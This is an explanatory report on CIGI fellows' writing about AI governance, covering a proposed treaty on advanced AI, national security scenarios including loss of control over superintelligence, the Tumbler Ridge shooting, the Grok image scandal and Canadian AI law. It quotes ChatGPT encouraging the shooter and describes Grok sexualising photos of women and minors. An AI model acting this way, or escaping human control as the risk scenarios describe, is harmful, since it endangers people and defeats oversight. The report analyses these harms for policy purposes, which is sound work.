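# What CIGI's Senior Fellows Write About Artificial Intelligence

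## Who writes about AI for CIGI and how the work is published

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, publishes research and commentary on how governments and international bodies should deal with new technology, the world economy and security. A good part of this work is now about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who write about AI for CIGI hold a CIGI title but work mainly elsewhere, as professors, lawyers, consultants and peace researchers. They write under their own names and express their own views, so it makes little sense to speak of a CIGI position on AI.

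### Founding, money and a change of subject

Jim Balsillie founded CIGI in 2001, while he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone. Two years later, he and his co-chief executive, Mike Lazaridis, endowed CIGI with company shares worth C$30 million, and the federal government matched their gift with a grant. Research Money, a newsletter on Canadian research funding, reported at the time that CIGI had sold the shares, as the federal agreement required, and that the endowment would yield about C$3.5 million a year. CIGI then had a staff of four and was about to move into a former Seagram's museum, with space set aside for Project Ploughshares, a peace research group of the Canadian Council of Churches. Ploughshares employs one of CIGI's main writers on military AI.

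Provincial money was less dependable than the endowment. Ontario had agreed to pay $30 million over ten years for a research programme on international law, and in 2018 that agreement supplied about a fifth of CIGI's income. The province cancelled the agreement in its 2019 budget. CIGI laid off 21 people that July, as Banger reported in *Waterloo think-tank lays off more than 20 employees* (2019). Early in 2020 it cut 11 more positions and reduced its annual budget from about $12 million to $8 million. CTV Kitchener's *CIGI eliminating 11 positions as it refocuses its strategy* links this second round of cuts to a new five-year plan and mentions no further loss of grants. CIGI still had substantial assets, which it had reported as about $175 million at the end of July 2019.

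CIGI's early research dealt with international relations and the international economy. On the document site Issuu, CIGI still describes its purpose as "multilateral governance improvements". In the notice at the back of Branka Marijan's *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, it instead offers "policy solutions for the digital era" and names its supporters as the governments of Canada and Ontario, and Balsillie. Three of the 14 research programmes listed on CIGI's *Publications* page have AI in their names: Military AI, AI Empowerment for a Prosperous Future, and the Global AI Risks Initiative, which works on international governance of severe risks from advanced AI. CIGI still publishes on economics too, and the page features new papers on China's economy and its central bank's digital currency.

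### Fellows, staff and outsiders

A senior fellow is an expert whom CIGI appoints to write and advise, usually alongside a main job elsewhere. Marijan, a typical case, is a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares and lectures at the University of Toronto. Rohinton Medhora, CIGI's president from 2012 to 2022, holds the separate title of distinguished fellow. Global Solutions Initiative's *About the Authors* lists his other post as professor of practice at McGill University. He comes to AI through his fields, innovation policy and international economics.

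Programme staff work for CIGI. Duncan Cass-Beggs runs the Global AI Risks Initiative, the programme behind CIGI's proposal for a framework convention on AI. He previously headed strategic foresight at the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, according to his contributor profile from a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, 2025).

The Digital Policy Hub is CIGI's programme for students and early-career researchers, but its fellows can have long professional experience. OpenCanada's *Patrick Spencer* describes a doctoral fellow at the Hub who has advised organisations on digital projects and AI adoption for more than twenty years and has held senior roles at companies including Deloitte, IBM and Accenture.

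Outside contributors hold no CIGI post. Mark Daley, a chief artificial intelligence officer, appears to be one. He argues in *Carney’s Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age* that Canada should build its AI coalitions around physical and legal basics such as power connections, export controls and procurement.

It is hard to say how many fellows CIGI has today. Banger said it had 46 research fellows in July 2019, just after the first layoffs, and CIGI expected some to leave and others to join.

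### The senior fellows who write on AI

Two of them come to AI from security work. Marijan follows United Nations disarmament talks for Ploughshares and writes about autonomous weapons and military decision-making. Her author note in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, from June 2026, confirms both her posts. Rafal Rohozinski is a principal of the SecDev Group and leads its practice on geopolitical digital risk. In his 2026 article *Sovereignty by Download*, he argues that governments and companies that rent American AI models can lose access whenever Washington changes the terms. He ends with questions that corporate boards should ask about geopolitical and technological risk, a subject close to his work at SecDev. The author note discloses that job and is worth reading before the article.

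Teresa Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy at the University of Ottawa. Policy Options' *Teresa Scassa* lists her as a CIGI senior fellow and a member of the Canadian Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, so she is fairly close to the people who advise on the federal AI law she comments on. James Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer with his own firm, covers patents and innovation. CIGI's *About the Authors* notes his work with the Council of Canadian Innovators, so he also takes part in the debate he writes about.

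Economists and trade specialists form the largest group. Danielle Goldfarb works on the digital economy and real-time data. eCampusOntario's page on her also lists a senior fellowship at the Munk School in Toronto and co-authorship of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. She co-directs the Canadian AI Adoption Initiative, which Joël Blit co-founded. Blit is an economist at the University of Waterloo, and Policy Options identifies him as a CIGI senior fellow too.

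S. Yash Kalash, an adviser on strategy and financial services, writes on digital currencies and more recently on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. *The Abundance Paradox* starts from the fact that most people get their income by selling labour. If AGI does the work, he argues, income flows to whoever owns the systems, the data and the computing power, and how to share it becomes a political decision. He considers two solutions. States could tax computing power or AGI profits and pay everyone a basic income, which might work in rich countries but would leave poorer ones dependent on foreign suppliers. Or AI companies could pay their users directly, which would weaken democratic accountability. Kalash expects a mixture of the two, because most states cannot build such systems and companies lack the legitimacy to govern them.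 The piece is an argument about what follows if AGI arrives, and it offers no figures or dates.

It is less clear whether three other writers still hold their fellowships in late 2026. Daniel Araya, a technology policy consultant, is listed as a senior fellow in the author note to *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security*, an older special report. He has five bylines, two of them on posts about robots, in *Sitemap* (2024), a list of that year's posts on CIGI's Substack newsletter. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre wrote two posts on the same list, one on freedom of thought and one on the CrowdStrike software outage. Jeni Tennison, a British data governance specialist, writes about how the public can take part in decisions about data and AI.

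### Aaronson on AI and trade

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University in Washington, DC, covers the widest range of subjects in the group. She directs the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, and CIGI's *About the Author* note lists her fields as trade, AI governance and human rights. Her recent work for CIGI concerns overcapacity, which occurs when an industry can produce more than it can sell at prices that cover its costs. She applied the term to AI in a 2024 column, *The Risk of AI Overcapacity Is Real and Growing*, and in 2026 she turned to AI's effects on factories in other industries.

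In *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*, Aaronson and Moreno expect AI to make factories smarter and more flexible. Countries that master the technology may dominate exports. Others would lose market share, and their governments would come under pressure to subsidise and protect domestic producers. Those governments would then have to decide whether to keep failing firms alive. National security, jobs, competition and fear of a recession are all respectable reasons to do so, but each rescue preserves capacity the market does not need. *Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing* (2026), a notice from Aaronson's faculty, the Elliott School of International Affairs, calls the result a new era of overcapacity.

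Their main historical evidence comes from earlier gluts. They write that for more than 50 years policy makers have failed to find shared ways to cut capacity or coordinate output in key sectors, and they conclude that Beijing, Washington and others must start to cooperate now.

The record is good evidence that governments will find it hard to agree. It is weaker evidence that AI will cause a glut, since a more flexible factory can also switch products when demand falls. The record also makes the remedy harder to defend, because if half a century of trying produced no shared solution, something must have changed for the next attempt to work. Aaronson and Moreno point to the size of the stakes, but higher stakes could just as well make each government hold on to its own factories.

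### Reviewed publications and opinion pieces

The manufacturing article is a commentary, and CIGI treats commentary differently from research. CIGI says its papers, special reports, policy briefs, essays and conference reports come out of its research and have all gone through "a review process". Opinions appear in a separate section of the website, and the statement about review does not cover them. Elsewhere CIGI calls its research peer-reviewed, which suggests that outside experts review it, but CIGI does not specify on its publications page who reads a draft or how many people do.

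Marijan has published in both formats. Marijan's policy brief of December 2025 opens with key points, cites 16 works that readers can check, and ends with detailed recommendations. Marijan's opinion piece of June 2026 is short and has no reference list. It responds to AI for All, the national strategy that Canada's government released on June 4. Opinion pieces are meant to appear quickly, and a policy brief would have come too late for the first round of debate. But readers of an opinion piece have to rely more on the author's reputation when they judge its factual claims.

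The brief and the opinion piece carry nearly the same disclaimer, that the opinions are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the views of" CIGI or its board of directors. Review does not make a text CIGI policy. CIGI lists an AI Use Standard among its own policies on its site, next to those on diversity and strategy.

### What CIGI posted in 2026

CIGI reposts its opinion pieces on Substack, and their titles give a rough measure of how much of its commentary concerns AI. CIGI's *Sitemap* (2026) lists 89 titles up to early August. Of these, 27 (30 percent) contain "AI" or "artificial general intelligence", or refer to chatbots, algorithms or autonomous weapons. Twenty-three contain at least one of the first two terms.

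Counting by title misses some pieces about AI. *Sovereignty by Download* is entirely about AI models, but its title doesn't mention AI, so it was added to the table by hand, bringing the total to 28. *When Human Bias Meets Machine-Scale Amplification* may well be about AI too, but it is not included. Several of the 28 pieces would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Titles | Example |
|---|---|---|
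| Harms, public trust and responsible use | 8 | *When Chatbots Fuel Violence, Who Pays the Price?* |
| Canadian strategy, regulation and partnerships | 6 | *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* |
| War and cyber security | 5 | *In the Age of AI, the Fog of War Thickens* |
| Economy, industry and energy | 5 | *After the Pop: Should the AI Economy Be Rescued or Set Adrift?* |
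| Chinese models and competition between states | 4 | *Chinese AI Models and the High-Stakes Fight for AI Neutrality* |

The other 61 titles cover subjects such as submarines, stablecoins, the Arctic, space launches and the World Cup. AI's share has hardly grown since 2024, when 24 of the 88 posts on CIGI's list, or 27 percent, counted as AI posts under the same title rule. The subjects of the AI titles have changed more than their total. Four from 2026 are about war, compared with none from 2024.

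Neither list covers all of CIGI's output, because both omit the reviewed publications. Marijan's December 2025 policy brief was No. 218 in its series, which has since reached at least No. 239. No. 239, by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, is about what the African idea of ubuntu (roughly, that people are persons through other people) can contribute to AI governance.

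## A proposed treaty on advanced AI and the harms of today's chatbots

The most ambitious AI proposal to come out of CIGI is a treaty. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written with Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara, while on the staff of the Global AI Risks Initiative. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets shared aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Its advantage is speed, since states can sign the general part first and then negotiate the urgent protocols without waiting for the contentious ones. The drawback is that states commit to little when they first sign. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on the same kind of treaty, describes the early obligations as "initially underspecified".

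The convention would have three aims: to share the benefits of AI across the world, to reduce its global risks, and to make decisions about its future legitimately. The paper predicts that markets will not share the benefits widely enough. It cites figures showing that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, against up to 91 percent in Europe, so many people could not use AI tools even if the tools were free. It also predicts that much of the profit will go to whoever controls the best systems. One remedy it mentions is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as one percent of world output. The paper argues that companies and states will make such promises more readily before anyone has the money.

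They object that a few people at a handful of companies in rich countries are making choices for everyone, including whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities.

### From shared danger to a treaty

The case for reducing risk by treaty starts from the forecast that AI systems may come to match and then far exceed people at most cognitive work, possibly within a few years, though the timing is very uncertain. Such systems could do catastrophic harm in two main ways. Someone could use them as weapons, for instance to design a new pathogen. Or people could lose control of systems that pursue their own goals, because no technique reliably aligns an AI's behaviour with human values.

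A pandemic or a runaway AI system would spread beyond the country where it started. Even a government that regulates its own companies well is therefore exposed to other governments' failures, and it can protect its citizens only by reaching an agreement with those governments. But each state could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it, so the agreement needs verification and enforcement. The CIGI paper finds neither in existing efforts, such as the G7's voluntary code of conduct or the March 2024 UN resolution on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the CIGI paper among several attempts to fill this gap.

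The step from cross-border harm to cooperation is the strongest part of the argument. It does not depend on when dangerous systems will arrive, and it holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. Strictly, though, it supports an agreement only among the few states that can build such systems. The case for including other states depends on fairness and on the expectation that the technology will get cheaper and spread. Cheating is a harder problem for the proposal, because the more a state stands to gain by breaking its word, the more the treaty needs inspectors and the less willing that state will be to admit them.

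### Four tiers and five bodies

The authors would start with a protocol on AI safety. States would promise not to allow, anywhere under their effective control, an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety. They would also enforce common standards and cooperate with inspections. How much the protocol restricts a system depends on its assessed risk:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
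|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No coordinated regulation; each government decides for itself |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint lab may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until safety measures lower the risk |

"Tolerable" is an odd word for something that only one laboratory in the world may run. The proposal's argument for the joint lab is that competing companies and countries cut corners on safety, and a single lab would have no competitors.

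Five bodies would run the system. A council of states would make the political decisions, including where each tier begins. A scientific commission would assess risks, and an agency would write the standards, accredit national licensing bodies and monitor compliance. The joint laboratory would do safety research and build the tier-three systems. An adjudicator would settle disputes. States could adapt existing institutions for some of these jobs.

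Suppose a company in a member state plans a large model that might help an amateur design a virus. The commission estimates the risk and advises the council and the agency. If the risk looks manageable, the company applies to its national licensing body, brings in outside evaluators and proves that it can protect the model's trained parameters from theft. If the commission puts the risk higher, the company has to give up the project. The joint lab may take it on only if the agency recommends it, the council authorises it and the likely global benefits justify it. If the model might escape human control, even the lab has to wait. The commission would keep revising its estimates, so a breakthrough in safety research could later lower the estimated risk of the same model.

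The commission has to classify a model before it exists, which is difficult because tests for dangerous capabilities require a trained model, and the upper tiers restrict training. The commission would have to rely on indirect signs such as the planned computing power or the size of the model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods of assessing risk are in their infancy. They would have regulators use the most conservative reasonable estimates where scientists disagree. This rule would give developers a motive to improve the science, but it would also let uncertainty alone stop a project in a field that has a great deal of it.

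Setting the thresholds is a political matter, and the authors look to other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. A council could easily adopt a similar number for AI, but showing that a particular model meets it would be much harder.

### A state that refuses

If a member state broke the protocol, the agency would monitor it and recommend a response, the adjudicator could propose penalties, and the council could apply sanctions. The proposal leaves open how the council would vote, which matters a good deal if the offender is one of the council's most powerful members.

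The protocol could begin with a core group of countries, but the authors want it to apply to every country eventually, because it would not bind those that stay out and even one of them could endanger the rest. Their main way of dealing with outsiders is to restrict computing power. If AI advances fast and safety research does not, they write, the licensing regime would have to keep outsiders from getting the computing power needed to produce dangerous models. That might work on a country that imports its chips, but it would have little effect on one that makes its own.

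Cass-Beggs and colleagues list incentives for joining and ways to verify compliance among their unanswered questions. They take some encouragement from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised serious risks from AI and the need to work together on them. The declaration is a weak precedent because it prohibits nothing. The paper explains what states should agree to much more clearly than why reluctant states would agree to it.

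### From the treaty to national security

In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs (2024) also pressed Canada to act at home, welcoming the $50 million Ottawa had budgeted for an AI Safety Institute and asking for a second body, inside government, to turn the institute's research into policy.

The Initiative then took its concerns to security officials at a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, came out on 6 February 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker, a website that lists Canadian policy documents. It credits Cass-Beggs as the Initiative's executive director. Da Mota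 had left in October 2025 for another Canadian policy institute.

The scenarios combine three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. These give 30 combinations for the year 2030, of which the workshop considered five:

- AI stalls near its present level, and misuse is the main worry.
- AI stops short of AGI, and users can mostly control it, but society hands over so many decisions that people gradually lose their influence.
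- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, and the danger is war.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence, and the danger is global tyranny.
- Nobody controls it, and humanity may not survive.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme cases because governments neglect them. They think human control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if one arrives soon, but they include that scenario because some companies and policy makers are counting on it. The scenarios come from a background paper that participants received before the workshop, so they reflect the Initiative's framing rather than conclusions 30 experts reached independently. Participants could comment on a draft but did not have to endorse the result.

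The report mainly recommends that governments prepare now for the possibility that AGI or superintelligence arrives within five years. It argues that even a five percent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This argument for planning is hard to fault, because planning costs little. But the report also recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has found the risk tolerable. That would give up a lot if the danger turned out to be remote, and a five percent chance of AGI does not justify it without some estimate of how likely AGI is to do harm.

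The 2026 report also goes further than the 2024 paper, in which a system's tier depended on its assessed risk and reaching AGI had no consequence in itself. The 2026 report would prohibit AGI, "appropriately defined", until it is approved. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also say more explicitly that if Washington and Beijing will not cooperate for now, other governments should lay the foundations of an agreement the two could join later.

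The tyranny scenario is also a problem for the treaty design. The joint lab would be the only place in the world allowed to run the most capable AI, so whoever captured the lab would have the power described in that scenario. The 2026 report does call for company, national and global checks against control by a single faction, which an international lab would badly need.

### What other CIGI writers ask for first

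Cass-Beggs had made the case for a treaty more briefly in CIGI's *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, a discussion with three senior fellows. The discussion is undated, but it mentions "recent events at OpenAI" and AI having "exploded this year", which suggests late 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Cass-Beggs asks first for international agreement on a process for handling the greatest risks. He does not want a general halt, and thinks many kinds of AI need little or no regulation.

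Susan Aaronson wants the US Congress to have the Securities and Exchange Commission write rules on the data behind AI, arguing that incomplete or unrepresentative data is a risk investors should know about. Developers would also have to keep records of where their data came from. Susie Alegre wants policy makers to take advice from experts on safety and human rights instead of "the AI salesmen". She warns that companies are making society dependent on their products while regulators hesitate. Jeni Tennison wants to put data and AI under democratic control, and judges success by whether the least advantaged people benefit.

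These are differences of emphasis. Alegre calls hype perhaps the most dangerous thing about the current AI wave and is impatient with headlines about an apocalypse, but she does not reject an agreement on catastrophic risk. Tennison and Cass-Beggs both object to a small group deciding for everyone. Tennison is thinking of employers, governments and big technology companies that already hold power, while Cass-Beggs is thinking of the people who may build far more capable AI.

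Kalash, whose article on AGI and scarcity appeared in 2026, asks governments to settle access and benefit sharing, along with safety oversight. He would treat AGI as critical infrastructure, like energy or telecommunications, which private companies build and the state regulates. He expects the rules to emerge through "incremental compacts" and not as one finished design. That prediction need not conflict with a treaty that creates five new bodies, because a framework convention is meant to grow by protocols. The 2024 paper gives a reason to hurry that his article lacks. If promises to share wealth are easier to get before the wealth exists, a slow series of compacts may come too late for the poorer countries he worries about.

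### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

In early 2026, two widely used chatbots drew public anger, and CIGI's opinion writers turned to harms that had already happened. The proposed protocol would not have covered these harms. A chatbot that helps one person kill, or helps thousands humiliate others, does terrible damage but does not threaten global public safety. On those grounds alone, it would fall in tier one, where each government makes its own rules.

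On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself, DW reported. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025. The company banned her account but did not contact the police, Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief asking two federal ministers to bring chatbots under such a law. She kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Altman later apologised to the town.

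In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, an outside contributor and law professor at Thompson Rivers University, argues that the law should not have required OpenAI to call the police. Canadian law already makes doctors report suspected child abuse and banks report suspicious transactions, but he thinks AI companies are in a different position. People write crime novels with chatbots, play violent games with them and vent their anger to them. To tell a real threat from these uses, a professional needs to know about the person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, but the company has only fragments of text. If the law punished companies for not reporting threats, they would report anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

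He also objects on privacy grounds, arguing that people use chatbots to think through painful things and will stop if any remark could bring the police. Geist (2026), a law professor writing outside CIGI, adds that the same logic would also apply to e-mails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

Some commentators have replied with a compromise in which companies would report to an independent commission of trained threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on. Diab rejects this too. He concedes that the commission might reduce overreporting, but argues that companies would still be scanning millions of private conversations to supply it with reports.

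Diab prefers voluntary standards. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, got Altman to promise that OpenAI would open a direct line to the federal police, use outside experts to improve its review of high-risk cases, and re-examine old cases. Solomon also planned to have the AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's model. Diab wants similar agreements with other companies, and thinks the larger failure may have been in mental-health care.

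But voluntary standards also require companies to scan conversations. OpenAI was already monitoring them, and under the promises that Diab welcomes, it would do so more carefully. His approach does avoid the legal pressure to overreport. As an article in Fortune (2026) points out, however, a legal duty to report could instead lead companies to monitor less, so that they don't learn anything they would have to report. The effect would depend largely on whether the law punished companies for failing to monitor or only for failing to report what they had found.

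Diab's account of the case also supports an argument against him. The police had visited the home several times over the shooter's mental health and had once seized guns there, so they had much of the context OpenAI lacked and were best placed to interpret a report. A contributor to The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, had already objected that OpenAI's promises left the company making the same decisions alone, only more aggressively, and called the underlying problem a "governance vacuum".

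More has come out since Diab wrote. Plaintiffs have filed 37 lawsuits in California, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that new suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, people at the company had recognised the danger from the chats alone, so Diab's point about missing context explains little about this case. It could still be right about the thousands of ambiguous cases a general duty would cover.

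In November, Follman (2026) reported on the conversations themselves in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. "You can still be twisted," ChatGPT told the shooter. "Just be clever about it." A duty to report does nothing about a chatbot that answers like this, which raises the questions of how the company built its product and what it owes the victims. CIGI had already posed the second question in the headline *When Chatbots Fuel Violence, Who Pays the Price?* before Diab's piece appeared, and a court may now have to answer it.

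### Grok and the duty of care

The other scandal was about product design from the start. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress women in photographs and pose them sexually. Van Rythoven writes in *Why Canada’s Reaction to the Grok Scandal Is So Muted* that many of the images showed minors. Musk restricted image generation to paying subscribers, but the abuse continued.

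In *The Grok Scandal Forces Reckoning on AI, Consent and Gendered Harms*, Evelyne Tauchnitz, an ethics researcher at the University of Lucerne, argues that the law has fallen behind what most people recognise as wrong. She objects to someone imposing a sexual meaning on a person without consent and spreading it where the victim cannot control it, rather than to nudity itself. Victims can try privacy or defamation law, but these fit poorly when the image is synthetic and many people contributed to it. Women suffer most, and abusers use such images to drive journalists, politicians and activists out of public life.

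Tauchnitz holds the company responsible as well as its users, because the harm was foreseeable. She supports a duty of care, which requires a platform to take reasonable steps in advance rather than simply delete images after complaints. Australia has announced plans for one. Regulators in Britain and the European Union are investigating X under existing online safety laws, and Canada's privacy commissioner has widened an inquiry, although the country has no dedicated online safety regulator. Dianna English, CIGI's director of programmes, writes more bluntly of a "culture of impunity" for online harms in the University of Cape Town's *Harmscapes*.

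Tauchnitz does not address the privacy objection, which has less force here because X can stop Grok undressing people without predicting what users will do next or sending anyone's conversations to the police. X does have to deal with consent, though, and it cannot tell from a photograph whether the person agreed. A tool that refused to sexualise any real person would also refuse people who wanted such pictures of themselves, and Tauchnitz regards those pictures as a different matter altogether.

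She wants binding law, while Diab wants voluntary standards. Neither discusses the other's case, but the two proposals are compatible because a legislature could require companies to build safer chatbots without making them report their users.

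## Canada's AI law and strategy: new rules, coordination and sovereignty

Canada has no general law on AI. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The bill went to a House of Commons committee in April 2023 and was still there when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). CIGI's writers have since disagreed about whether Canada should try again to pass an AI law, and about how to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

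### What AIDA would have done

AIDA would have set common requirements for designing, developing and using AI systems, and prohibited conduct that could seriously harm people. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces the purposes clause, which presents the common requirements as a way to regulate trade between provinces and countries.

Some duties applied only to "high-impact" systems. The law firm BLG (2022) explained that anyone responsible for one would have had to notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The company would have reported on its own product to a minister, whereas Diab opposes a duty to report users to the police. The minister could also have appointed a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated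 most powers to that person.

Critics objected to the law's narrow idea of harm and to an enforcer inside the minister's department. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*, from October 2023, reports their view that the law should also cover collective harms and workers' rights. For example, a hiring system that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants might not cause any one of them a loss large enough to report.

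Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau were equally critical in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, which CIGI published in 2023. They argued that AIDA would neither promote a responsible industry nor protect citizens. They found that the bill lacked substance and left key terms undefined, so nobody could tell what their rights and obligations would be.

That autumn, the government proposed amendments to make clear that the law would cover AI in health care, policing and the moderation of online content, Tech Newsday reported. Developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have had to assess and reduce the risk of biased output before release, and the commissioner would have gained stronger powers. The changes addressed some of the bill's vagueness but did not satisfy Teresa Scassa, a CIGI senior fellow and law professor, who told The Logic that the bill's structure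 was already fixed. Scassa saw no advantage in regulating first and wanted a national conversation before any regulation.

In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) note how closely the bill's drafters tied it to economic development, and they blame the bill's own failings for the delay that killed it. That explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because a well-drafted bill still in committee would also have died when the session ended.

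### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government released its AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026. The government's main concern is that Canadians invent AI but don't use it much. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) reports that only 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government wants 60 percent to use it by 2034, and sees low trust as one of the main obstacles. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and slightly more Canadians think AI harms society (36 percent) than think it does good (34 percent).

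The strategy has six pillars: protecting people, teaching skills, increasing AI adoption, building infrastructure, growing Canadian companies and forming alliances. The largest new sums are for business. Smaller firms get $700 million worth of affordable computing power. A $500 million fund will invest in promising AI companies, sometimes taking shares in them, and another $500 million will support adoption in the regions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets $50 million. The government also plans a public supercomputer and a certification scheme to help people recognise trustworthy AI products.

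According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), Ottawa signalled in its strategy that it would deal with AI risks through targeted legislation. The government introduced the first such bill, C-36, on 15 June. It would replace the 25-year-old federal privacy law for the private sector and create a new regulator. Companies could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for certain offences. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the bill has provisions on automated decisions but no separate AI statute. In effect, the government has brought back the privacy half of Bill C-27 without the AI half, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It has also promised online safety laws meant to make interactions with chatbots safe.

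The strategy is weakest on the private sector. Federal agencies must already follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions, which requires an impact assessment, notice to the people affected and human oversight. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praises that directive but finds no clear oversight authority for private companies' AI and a heavy reliance on voluntary compliance. Bill C-36 would narrow the gap if it passes, at least where a company uses personal data to make decisions about people.

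### Coordinating other countries' rules

In June 2026, *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* argued that Canada should not fill the gap with a comprehensive law. Tyler Stevenson and Matthew da Mota, who wrote it, are not senior fellows. Stevenson is an undergraduate who once held a Digital Policy Hub fellowship, and da Mota is the former staff member who co-wrote the national security scenarios.

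They argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies adapt to its rules. Companies have to accept local rules to reach customers in the European Union, which has 450 million people, the United States, which has 330 million, and China, which has 1.4 billion. A Canadian rulebook would therefore add paperwork to what those markets already require, and very small firms would bear the cost. More than 98 percent of Canada's technology companies are small or micro-sized, and 85 percent have fewer than ten employees, so they have no compliance department. The head of Canvass AI, an industrial AI company in Toronto, told a World Trade Organization committee that complying across jurisdictions was one of the company's highest costs in reaching markets.

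Stevenson and da Mota want Canada to make different countries' existing AI rules work together. Their main tool is mutual recognition, under which one country accepts a safety or compliance assessment made in another. They also propose shared documentation templates and joint "sandboxes", where a company could test a system against several countries' rules at once. Canada could build on its 2025 G7 presidency and its digital partnership with the European Union. Stevenson and da Mota would reserve domestic rules for needs particular to Canada, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights, French-language obligations, banking, telecommunications and the government's own use of AI.

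Their position is closer to AI for All than they suggest. They warn that the strategy could add another layer of rules, but the government is planning targeted laws much like those they accept. It is also renewing funding for work on AI standards, partly to help Canadian products enter foreign markets.

Their figures on small firms support the claim about compliance costs, but their figure on emigration is less useful. They cite a study of nearly 3,000 venture-backed start-ups with Canadian founders, in which only a third of the high-potential companies launched in 2024 still had their headquarters in Canada. Canada had no AI law to drive them away, and a company that moves to the United States must still follow European rules to sell in Europe. The government offers a simpler explanation, that firms move south for customers and capital.

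Stevenson and da Mota also write that the EU AI Act "is now fully in force", which is misleading. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the last main stage in August 2028. The rules for high-risk systems, which they single out, start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the delay to these rules received final approval on 29 June 2026, the same month as their article. Even under the European Commission's earlier timetable, most rules would have applied only from August 2026.

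The error affects their proposal, because Europe does not yet require the high-risk assessments that Canada would recognise. Ottawa therefore has more than a year to negotiate before the requirement begins.

Companies that sell only in Canada pose a bigger difficulty. Stevenson and da Mota say that a firm that already complies with European or South Korean rules has shown that it shares Canada's values. But a firm with eight employees and no foreign customers has not complied with any such rules, so mutual recognition does not protect the people who use its product. Canada would need to either write a domestic rule for such firms or decide that their products are not risky enough to need one.

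### One regime for the world

Daniel Araya, a senior fellow, and Javier Ruiz-Soler, a former visiting fellow at the Digital Policy Hub, had earlier proposed a more ambitious response to the same patchwork of rules. They wrote *We Need a Global AI Strategy, What Role for Canada?* after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, while AIDA was still before Parliament. They count AIDA among the competing rules that make regulation needlessly complicated, and they want a single global approach, with independent bodies that have the authority to assess compliance and enforce the rules.

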